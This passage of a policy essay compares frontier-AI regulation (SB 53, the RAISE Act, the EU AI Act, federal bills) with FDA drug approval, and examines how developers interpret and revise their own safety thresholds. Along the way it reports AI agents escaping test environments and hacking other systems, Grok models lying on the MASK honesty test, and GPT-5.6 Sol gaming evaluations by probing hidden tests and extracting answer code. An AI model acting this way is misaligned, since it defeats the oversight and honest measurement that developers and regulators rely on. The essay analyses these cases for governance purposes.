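Committing to a plan in advance protects people only if someone compares the plan with the report and can act on a mismatch. The FDA does both. The *New England Journal*'s editors left the comparison to readers, *JAMA*'s editors left registry errors to the registries, and *The Lancet*'s editors left it to the researchers to respond. Cost doesn't justify skipping the check, since even seven hours of checking would cost very little compared with the $35 million that Oostrom gives as the average cost of a late-stage drug trial.

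To tell whether a trial's outcome changed after the start, a checker needs a dated copy of the plan that the researchers can't quietly replace, and the plan needs to be specific enough that a departure from it is clear. An AI regulator would need the same two things to notice a developer changing its alarm threshold midway through testing.

Even a perfect check that a trial reported its registered outcome can't fix a badly chosen outcome. The makers of the heart-rhythm drugs tested in CAST could have registered the suppression of extra heartbeats as their primary outcome, measured it and reported it in full. COMPare would have found no fault with that trial, and its check would not have prevented any of the deaths the drugs caused.

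## What AI law lets regulators choose, and what happens if they refuse

The makers of the heart-rhythm drugs needed the FDA's approval to sell them. The agency accepted a poor endpoint, but it could have rejected it and kept the drugs off the market. Under most AI law, by contrast, a developer may release its model unless an official has both the power and the evidence to stop it, and in some places no official has that power.

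*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) contrasts AI companies, which test behind closed doors, with drug companies, which must run trials under the FDA's rules. But drug companies also design and pay for their own tests. The bigger difference is the reversion point, which is the outcome if the regulator doesn't act. If the FDA does nothing, nobody can sell the drug.

### How drug law changed its default

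The FDA has had this advantage only since 1962. Under the 1938 law, an application to sell a new drug took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60 days. She was still holding up the application in late 1961, when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. The following year Congress changed the law so that companies had to wait for the agency's approval.

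The FDA finds it much harder to remove a drug from the market than to refuse to approve one. In 2011 it approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, based on a surrogate endpoint. A large trial found no benefit in 2019, FDA staff proposed withdrawal in 2020, and the agency withdrew its approval in April 2023. If the same trial had come before approval, the drug would probably never have gone on sale.

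### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The statute defines the dangers broadly, as incidents in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but the developer picks the tests and thresholds. The developer must also publish a report on each new model summarizing its risk assessments, but it can do so on the day of release, and no official has to approve the model first.

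*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law trusts companies to design their own practices because they hold much of the expertise. The law also lets the government check companies' claims and produces evidence for later laws. California still has to decide how detailed a framework must be, which will affect how much a developer can leave to its own judgement.

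The state can penalise a developer for breaking its promises, but not for promising little. Gallagher notes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the penalty is capped at $1 million per violation, at a time when Anthropic's revenue was reportedly nearing $20 billion a year. At that rate, the company would take in $1 million in less than half an hour.

New York's legislature at first went further, passing a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban, and the final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). One difference is that New York's Department of Financial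 Services gets broad authority to make rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out. The department could use that authority to demand fuller frameworks, which would give it something like a partial power to amend the developer's offer. Illinois has also adopted a law modeled on California's.

### The European Union

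The EU's AI Act gives officials more options. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These developers have to evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which names four dangers that every signatory must examine: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Each developer decides how much risk it will accept and has to justify that level. It normally sends the European Commission a report on the model before release, but it doesn't have to wait for a reply.

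Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents from the developer. If the documents don't show whether the developer complied, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then call on the developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, that is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

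The power to evaluate may matter more than the fines. A regulator that can run its own tests no longer has to rely on the developer's evidence, and can reject a threshold based on information the developer didn't provide. This depends on access to the model. The Act leaves the detailed arrangements, including the role of independent experts, to further rules, which the Commission has been drafting. An outside evaluator limited to the public version would learn much less than Anthropic did from a version without the usual safeguards. The rules will therefore help the Commission most if they give it a version without refusals and enough time and computing power to test it.

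The Commission has barely begun to use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, 2026) says some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission can act only once a model is released, even if dangers arise while the developer is still testing it.

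### Washington's voluntary reviews

Congress has not passed a law on the most advanced models. Shortly before 4 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new models by federal agencies, Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call. In September, six companies signed a White House accord on audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. The companies have until the end of December to hire outside auditors, but the accord remains nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

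Officials may have more say in practice. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. OpenAI's decision to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request fits that description. A request is weaker than a veto because a company that declined could still release the model, though it would risk angering the government, which buys software and controls exports. How much such requests constrain developers depends on what they think would happen if they refused.

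### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's proposals

The FRONTIER Act would add legal duties and let the federal government halt a model, but release would remain the default. Under the text introduced in the House in July 2026, each large developer would identify its own thresholds, and the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks. The very largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier. To get a licence, a verifier would have to propose benchmarks and methods that the department finds adequate, so someone other than the developer would propose part of the test.

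The verifier would judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This definition sets no standard of proof, so two verifiers could agree on the evidence and still disagree about whether a 70% chance that the benefits are greater is enough.

None of this would delay a release. A developer could publish its risk assessments when it deployed a model. It would have to list the assessments, their results and the extent of any outside help, but it would not have to say how hard it tried to elicit dangerous abilities. The verifier would have to report only once every six months. Anthropic reported on one model in June 2026 and on its successor in September, so a model could be released and replaced between two of the verifier's reports.

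The Secretary of Commerce would have the power to stop a model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's authors, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full written one. Renewing the 90-day order would require a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. The bill defines "imminent" as present or impending, and lawyers could dispute whether that covers a model that makes a weapon somewhat easier to build.

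The July bill went to committee, and Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November. Hashim and colleagues report that the revision, unlike the original, leaves stronger state laws in place. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the July text, is not formally a sponsor of the new bill.

Anthropic's own draft bill would have made it harder for the government to intervene than the FRONTIER Act would. Politico published the draft in October, after the company had circulated it privately in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026), officials could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The model would presumably stay in use until a judge decided. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue an order first and defend it afterwards. Anthropic's draft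 also overrode some state laws, but the company promised to rewrite that wording.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stronger measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This hold would be automatic, like the FDA's, but would apply to the developer's own research instead of sales. The plan is an outline for legislation and has not become a bill.

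### Bills that would change the default

Two newer proposals would put more of the burden on developers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues think SAFE is the strongest of the current bills, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

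Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier proposal from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would have made developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before sale.

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who can stop a model | If no official acts |
|---|---|---|---|
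| US drug law | In force | FDA, by withholding approval | No sale |
| SB 53 | In force | Nobody | Release |
| RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Nobody | Release |
| EU AI Act | Commission enforcing since August 2026 | Commission, usually after release | Release |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised in November, not passed | Commerce Secretary, by temporary order | Release |
| Anthropic's draft | Under revision | A court, at the government's request | Release |
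| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Commerce Secretary | Models must still meet federal standards |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced 3 December | The regulator, by withholding approval | No release |

### What the bargaining model predicts

In the earlier model, the developer wanted a test with a strictness of 20, the regulator wanted 80, and a ban counted as 100. Suppose an AI model goes on sale at the developer's preferred 20 unless the regulator challenges it. A challenge succeeds with probability p and results in a ban. If it fails, the AI model stays on sale at 20. A regulator that brings a challenge will end up, on average, 20p + 60(1 − p) points from its ideal. To avoid a challenge, the developer has to offer a test with a strictness of 20 + 40p.

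Under SB 53, no official can challenge a model for being too dangerous, so p is zero and the developer gets its ideal. The real figure may be a little higher, because a developer that has to publish its framework may be embarrassed by a bad one. An even chance of success raises the offer to 40. Only a regulator that is certain to win gets 60, the same offer as under a law that requires approval.

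A delayed ban has much the same effect as an uncertain one. Suppose a developer sells each model for a year before replacing it. If a ban takes effect after nine months, it covers a quarter of that year, and the developer can offer 30. Under the FRONTIER Act, a 45-day order followed by a 90-day one would cover 37% of the year. The developer could then offer about 35, even if the Secretary is sure to win the hearing, although renewals would raise that figure. The Commission can have a model withdrawn permanently, so the EU's position depends mainly on its speed and willingness to act.

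The regulator may also dislike taking a product away from people who use it. If this lowers its payoff by 15 points whether or not the challenge succeeds, an even chance of winning produces an offer of only 25. The calculation also assumes that a late ban still does some good. If anyone can download a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), a recall would not retrieve the copies, so a power to act only after release is worth very little.

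The default also determines who is worse off when evidence is missing. In the earlier example, there was a 57% chance that a silent developer's model was unsafe. That would be ample reason to withhold approval under the MONITOR Act, but under Anthropic's draft it would hardly prove to a court that a catastrophe was imminent.

The regulator's best fallback is a default test it would choose itself. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to this, because a developer that disliked the government's standards could not escape them by refusing to negotiate. A plain approval requirement gives the regulator a weaker fallback.

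### Whether governments know enough to write the rules

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, has defended laws that leave the details to developers. In Gallagher's summary of the argument, AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so it is arguably a strength that SB 53 doesn't prescribe them, and technologists should lead. OpenAI's record gives this some support. If a statute had required the two flawed biology tests that OpenAI retired in September, the company might have had to keep running them until lawmakers amended the law.

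Ball wants developers to be supervised rather than left to govern themselves. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes his "private governance" as a version of a scheme in which the state sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private bodies to certify that developers meet them.

Gallagher, whose organisation tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, replies that it is easy to follow a weak document. An auditor checking a developer against an undemanding framework will probably find that it complied. Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner document to satisfy SB 53. The annual audit in the FRONTIER Act has the same limitation, because the auditor reports on whether the developer substantially complied with its own framework. The bill's licensed verifiers would do the more useful job of judging whether the framework was adequate.

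In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund ask that the government, not AI companies, set binding standards. Gallagher is less sure that officials should write the technical parts, and points to a compromise used in accounting, where an expert nonprofit board writes the rules for American companies' accounts and a federal regulator oversees the board. A similar board for AI could replace a faulty test faster than Congress could, and it would have no model to sell. But it would still have to recruit people who understand these models, many of whom work for the developers.

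Ball's argument is mainly about who should write the tests. Congress did not have to know how to design a drug trial to change the FDA's default in 1962, and it could require approval for AI models while leaving developers to propose the evidence. The argument is stronger against government-set standards like those in the SAFE AI Act, because officials would have to write them well and keep them current. A plain approval requirement avoids this difficulty, but it needs a regulator willing to hold back a useful product when the evidence is poor. The FDA had the power to hold back aducanumab and chose not to use it.

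## How developers have written, read and changed their own thresholds

A developer that writes its own safety framework also interprets it when a model comes close to a threshold, and can rewrite it later. It can often make these changes openly and remain in compliance, unlike a researcher who departs from a drug trial's plan by switching outcomes.

The Midas Project, Gallagher's organisation, has collected several disputes of this kind. It looks for broken promises, so its cases aren't a fair sample, and the companies would describe some of them differently.

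### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic's main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), began as a set of commitments to put certain safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a certain capability. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53 and suggested that the law would make every company spell out how it assesses and reduces risk.

Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the law. According to Gallagher, the new framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The detailed commitments stayed in the RSP, which has no legal force.

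Ordinary legal caution could explain this. California penalises only broken promises, so a careful lawyer would advise any company to promise little in its legal framework. Anthropic may still have fully intended to keep the RSP's commitments. In the bargaining model, its ideal might be 50 for a rule it can revise and 20 for one that a state can enforce. But when Anthropic dropped one of the RSP's central commitments a few weeks later, California had no corresponding promise to enforce.

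### OpenAI's "ambiguous" clause

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. As Gallagher reads the framework, that rating requires safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

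OpenAI said the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only to models that could also work on their own over long periods, and that it had no robust way to test for this ability. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, both concluded that the wording was clear and the safeguards applied.

Even if OpenAI was right about what it had meant, its reading makes the safeguards depend on a finding that the company can't reliably make. Until there is a good test of long-range autonomy, OpenAI can release the model without those safeguards. A more cautious reading would assume the model had the ability until a test ruled it out. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, since that party could have been clearer. But Gallagher points out that no independent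 body settles disputes about a safety framework before a model ships.

### Google's new Deep Think and its old evaluations

In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google commits to running new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 models. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

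The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that the updated Deep Think had been running on a new model.

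That inference is plausible but unproven. Google's first answer, even if accurate, has a problem. The framework's test is whether performance rose, and a reasoning mode can make the same underlying model much more capable. Google's second answer is better. A high score on puzzles doesn't show that a model is dangerous, and if Google did run further evaluations, it may have kept its promise to evaluate. Outsiders could not check because Google had not published the results.

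### xAI and a model that lies half the time

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft in February 2025 that was mostly placeholders. A fuller version followed that August, six months late. It included an unusually clear threshold. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test that pressures a model to say something false and checks the answer against what the model otherwise appears to believe.

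One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company said the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher answers that the danger of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts on a user's behalf, as coding models do.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but the figure makes sense only as a rate of lying, like the 71.9%, since Gallagher also places it just below a limit on lying. So Grok 4.1 Thinking passed, by one percentage point. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone could move such a score by about three points either way, so the result would hardly distinguish a model just inside the limit from one just outside it.

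xAI's choice of limit mattered as much as its reading of it. If it had set the limit at 40%, it would have had to hold back both models or find another exemption. A model that lies in nearly half of the test's scenarios complied with the rule in full.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

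Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason, writing that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic had found that a model crossed certain thresholds, it would have had to slow down at great commercial cost while its rivals carried on. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

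Suppose a team thinks there is an even chance that a model has crossed a threshold. If crossing it means writing a longer report, the team can say so. If it means stopping work for six months, everyone involved has a strong reason to look for another argument that the model falls short. A severe penalty for a finding of danger can therefore make that finding less likely, even if nobody lies. This is a serious argument for milder consequences, at least while the company that would bear them also makes the finding, but it is an equally good argument for keeping the penalty and having someone else make the finding.

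In 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that companies would easily discard commitments of this kind once they became inconvenient, because AI development depends on investors who won't tolerate promises that reduce their returns. Gallagher thinks the RSP's requirements were sound and failed because they bound only Anthropic. On that view, the same requirements might have survived if a law had imposed them on every developer.

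### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

The best-documented dispute is over whether AI has doubled the speed of Anthropic's own progress. AI that speeds up AI research could lead to systems that improve faster than anyone can make them safe, and Anthropic treats this as one of its catastrophic risks.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged the risk from automated research to be very low. By then, its models had *saturated* most of its tests of independent work, meaning they scored too high for the tests to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

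In its original review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had counted a missing answer to one question as a "no", and the sample was only 16 people. Even if all of them had answered "no" to a question, as many as 17% of their colleagues could plausibly have answered "yes".

Anthropic then revised the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version that took effect in July, which has two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that AI automating the research is the cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

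Anthropic regards a doubling as a possible early warning. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz quotes the company as saying that it most fears AI progress feeding on itself until a single year brings the equivalent of a thousand to ten billion times more computing power.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers its models up to 15 July. It lists changes to the RSP since February, including changes to this threshold and the one for novel biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz thinks the new wording on AI research is harder to follow but acceptable. He is more worried about the weapons threshold, which now covers only models that could substitute for scarce human experts and leaves out other ways a model might help. Anthropic made that change in the same half-year that it described its finding on novel weapons as much less clear than before.

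On AI research, Anthropic said in August that AI had made its work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differ. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

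METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

### A disagreement about proof

Anthropic and METR both thought the factor was around two and might exceed it, but they differed over how to treat an estimate that close to the threshold. As Cotra summarises it, the threshold doesn't specify how confident Anthropic has to be that progress has doubled. A central estimate just below two would fall short if a doubling had to be more likely than not, but would cross the threshold if a serious possibility were enough.

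The purpose of an early warning favours the lower standard. If missing a real doubling were four times as bad as a false alarm, Anthropic should raise the alarm as soon as it thinks the chance of a doubling is more than one in five, rather than waiting until a doubling is more likely than not.

The word "expect" also makes it harder to tell when the threshold has been met. Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. But a company that expects its progress to double within months might already meet a condition that counts expected progress, depending on the period it covers. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its investigation, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

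### METR's estimate and how it moves

METR also made its own estimate of the speed-up. Its staff worked with Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on the same day as its review. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version.

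The main public evidence is an index called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single scale. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores have risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives most of the figures in this table, which are all multiples of the earlier pace:

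| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Before the latest internal models were added | about 1.7 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's overall judgement | around 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

An analyst could therefore place Anthropic on either side of the threshold by making defensible choices. The estimate of 1.7 comes from one of Anthropic's own system cards, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says it rose to 1.9 because newer internal models were added. Outsiders, who would normally have only the public models, could argue that one of them, Mythos, was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

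METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests, in which case including those models could hide some of Anthropic's real improvement.

The factor also depends on the baseline. METR mainly compares with March 2024 to October 2025, while the threshold refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. If AI had already sped up progress by 10% during METR's baseline period, a factor of 1.9 would become about 2.1. If Anthropic's fastest sustained pace before AI help was 10% above METR's baseline, the factor would instead fall to about 1.7.

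The question of cause also leaves room for interpretation. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it only about 1.7 times as fast. As Cotra summarizes the rule, it requires only that the overall doubling be plausibly due to AI, but a developer that wanted more time could still argue that AI alone must double the pace.

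### Faster researchers and faster progress

In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded that coding tools alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree. Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and the argument depends on a line of code being worth as much as it used to be. Even if Kwa is right, making researchers twice as productive doesn't make AI improve twice as fast.

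Even if Kwa is right, Anthropic could have been below its threshold. Cotra explains that better models come partly from more computing power and partly from better algorithms. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. Cotra suggests the real figure may now be around ten times, because the easiest discoveries are made first.

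In the same model, doubling researchers' output makes algorithms improve only about 1.4 times as fast. Two companies could both describe their threshold as "AI doubles the speed of our research", but one that tied it to researchers' output would reach it much sooner than one that tied it to overall progress.

Anthropic also tests directly whether a model could replace its researchers. In one test, CoBench, a model has to find the cause of problems that the company's staff have already solved. The test excludes problems that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, handled reliably. Anthropic chose both the problems and the threshold, a score of 85%, at which it thinks a model could fully substitute for its research staff. Its best internal model, known only as Model 2, scored 62.8%, and Mythos Preview scored 54.8%.

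### What crossing the threshold would have cost

Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, so declaring in August that it had reached the threshold would not have forced it to stop work. But it would have had to account for the safeguards it had planned to finish by then. According to the list Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic intended to complete ambitious security projects, keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for trouble, systematically check Claude's behaviour, and become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it rewards for doing so. Mowshowitz judges that the company was not close to finishing all of this.

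Declaring the threshold crossed would therefore have meant admitting that the safeguards were late. This pressure is milder than the kind Karnofsky described, but it pushes in the same direction. It may not have affected the wording in August, because Anthropic really did think its estimate was more likely too high than too low.

### Outdated tests and better evidence

Developers sometimes have to change their rules because their tests stop working. Anthropic couldn't keep relying on tests that its models had saturated, and a survey of 16 people was a poor replacement. A rule based on the measured pace of progress is better than either. Such a rule also made the August dispute possible, because METR could compare a measurement with a threshold.

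New evidence can explain a change of verdict as well. METR's October estimate of a factor of 1.9 rests on models and data that Anthropic didn't have in July, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's August statement was wrong at the time. Informed outsiders had guessed lower still. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Anthropic also attributed Mythos's jump in capability to causes other than AI, and METR thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

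Some of Anthropic's disclosures went against its interest in looking safe. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse that the company revealed in the August report. In the same report, Anthropic lowered a safety verdict it had given itself in February. It also gave METR the private report that showed the public wording was too confident.

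Anthropic also keeps a public, dated log of changes to its safety goals, with reasons. In one entry, Anthropic says it has become sceptical that isolated computer networks are feasible in the next year or two, though it still plans to complete the first phase of that work. In another, which it calls a clarification, it changes when it will update the public version of Claude's constitution, the document that describes how the model should behave. It had planned to do so within 90 days of relevant internal changes, and now says the public version will match the one most recently used in training. By the standard that medical journals apply to trials, declaring a change and giving a reason is correct reporting. But the log only shows that Anthropic explained its changes, and nobody outside the company had to agree to them.

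These explanations fit some cases better than others. Outdated tests can't explain xAI's exemption for a coding model, because xAI had published the rule only a week earlier. They also don't explain OpenAI's reading of its framework, where the problem was that a test didn't exist. New evidence could justify Google's launch if Google's additional evaluations were sound, but only Google has seen them.

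Mowshowitz no longer takes safety frameworks literally. He expects a company to modify a threshold or find some other way around it if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act as though an obviously dangerous model had crossed it even if the model technically falls short. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions so far about what to release, but he still wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think the case shouldn't count, because people rushing to release a product will find reasons why it shouldn't.

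He also accepts that a rule nobody may ever loosen will be lenient from the start, and asks instead for a much higher bar for changes, especially when a decision is pending. A developer could meet that demand by applying a looser threshold only to models it hasn't yet begun to test, so the old threshold would still apply to the model that made the change look attractive.

### Close calls that nobody sees

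A collection of disputes can't show how often developers bend their rules. Suppose developers made 200 judgements about thresholds in a year and critics disputed four, or 2%. Most of the 200 would concern models far from any threshold. If only ten were close calls, and all four disputes were about those, critics would have disputed 40% of the close calls. Nobody publishes a count of close calls. The Midas Project also has little reason to record a developer that quietly kept an inconvenient promise, and it can't record a lenient judgement that never became public.

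The cases also can't show what would have happened under other rules. Without a MASK threshold, xAI might have released the same two models on the same days, or it might have released a later model that lied 60% of the time. Anthropic's old promise to pause might have been empty, or it might have pushed the company to finish safeguards early to avoid a pause. The public record would show no pause in either case.

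Anthropic's decision to use Model 2 only internally is ambiguous in the same way. Mowshowitz can think of several good reasons for it, such as the model being too specialised to sell, too dangerous to release, or too useful to competitors. If a safety rule kept the model off the market, that would be evidence that a developer can be constrained by its own rules, but outsiders can't tell whether one did.

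## How choices in testing and reporting move the results

Even when nobody disputes a threshold, the score compared with it depends on the tester's choices. This is also true of independent testers. In June 2026, METR's estimate of one OpenAI model's ability varied by a factor of more than 20, depending on how METR counted cheating.

### One model with three time horizons

A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives estimates for many leading models, based on their attempts at software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works for two hours. The measure matters for safety because a model that can complete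 long technical projects might be able to automate AI research.

The OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, often cheated. In one task it used its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests that would grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same software, and calculated the horizon in three ways:

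| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester drops those four attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because looking up the answer doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task itself. Dropping the attempts, though seemingly neutral, left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the top of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, nearly six years of full-time work.

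METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, and its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. METR is unlikely to have picked a rule to suit OpenAI, because it had its standard rule before it tested Sol and it published all three results, although OpenAI had a right to review the text.

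A developer free to choose how to score cheating might choose differently for different audiences. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. That result would be poor advertising but would reassure a regulator. A rule as cautious as OpenAI's for refusals in biology tests would count cheating as success.

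### Twelve hours or seven

METR's estimates also depend on routine statistical choices, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows. The standard analysis assumes that a model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR finds the values of h and β that best fit the model's results on about 230 tasks.

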